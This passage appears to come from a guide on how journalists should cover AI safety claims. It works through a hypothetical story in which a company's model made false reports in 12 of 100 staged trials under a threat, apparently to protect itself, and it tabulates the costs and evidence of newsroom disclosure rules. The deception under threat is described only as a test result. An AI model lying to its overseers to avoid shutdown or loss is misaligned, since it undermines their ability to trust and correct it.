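The trials without the threat matter as much as the 12 false reports. If the model had made the false claim 11 times without any threat, the story would be about an unreliable product rather than a machine protecting itself. Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist doesn't mention such comparisons, but a reporter should ask for one whenever a company says why its model misbehaved.

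The 12% figure is also imprecise, because with 100 trials the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 7% to 20%. Reporters can put this range lower in the story, since the larger uncertainty is whether the threat and deleted file in the test resemble anything the model would encounter in actual use.

The "chilling sign" is gone because it was a forecast. It could return further down if it is attributed to a named person, with a reason for it and a response from someone who disagrees. The chief scientist's quote is also gone because it showed only that Norvale wanted to seem surprised.

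The last paragraph will be the hardest to get past an editor. If it named only the Harbor Fellowship, readers wouldn't learn that the reporter and the outside expert depend on the same donor. Such overlaps may become more common as Tarbell spends the $10 million that Tani reported. Disclosure shows readers the shared donor but doesn't make the expert independent, so the reporter should now call a second expert with no money from either Alder or Norvale.

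A dismissive opening, such as "In its latest publicity stunt, Norvale claims its chatbot is dangerous," would break the same rules because it alleges a motive without evidence and leaves out the test. The headline needs the same care as the text. "AI model made false reports in staged tests, maker says" is accurate, though less exciting than "AI lies to its creators."

### What the rules cost

The rewritten opening has 138 words, compared with 51 in the original. Other rules take time or money, or depend on access that a company can refuse.

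| Rule | Main cost | Evidence that it improves coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a list of major donors | Gifts from people who want to stay anonymous | None found |
| Disclose funders in the story, including those behind an intermediary | Checking donor lists against the names in the story; a sentence or two | None found; the experiments measured readers' trust, not accuracy |
| Refuse donors with a stake in the subject | Lost money, and perhaps a lost reporter | None found |
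| Replace canned quotes | An interview | In health news, little difference unless the speaker was independent |
| Consult an independent expert | Hours or days, plus access to the evidence | Less exaggeration in health news, but from only 46 stories |
| Describe the test and who ran it | Reading the technical report; 50 to 100 words | None found |
| Separate results from forecasts | An extra paragraph | None found |
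| Report surveys, or probabilities with reasons | Longer interviews and more space | None found |

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these codes or checklists makes coverage of AI more accurate. Kapoor and Narayanan based their checklist on reading published stories, and Wilson states that the advice to researchers is not based on experiments. A newsroom could test the checklist by giving it to editors on alternate weeks and asking outside specialists to rate the stories without knowing which were edited with it.

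A reporter with an hour before deadline can still describe the test, say who ran it and check the donor list. Calling an independent expert is the rule with the most evidence behind it, but it is also one of the slowest to follow and may be impossible if the company won't release its transcripts. In that case, the story can at least say that the company withheld them.
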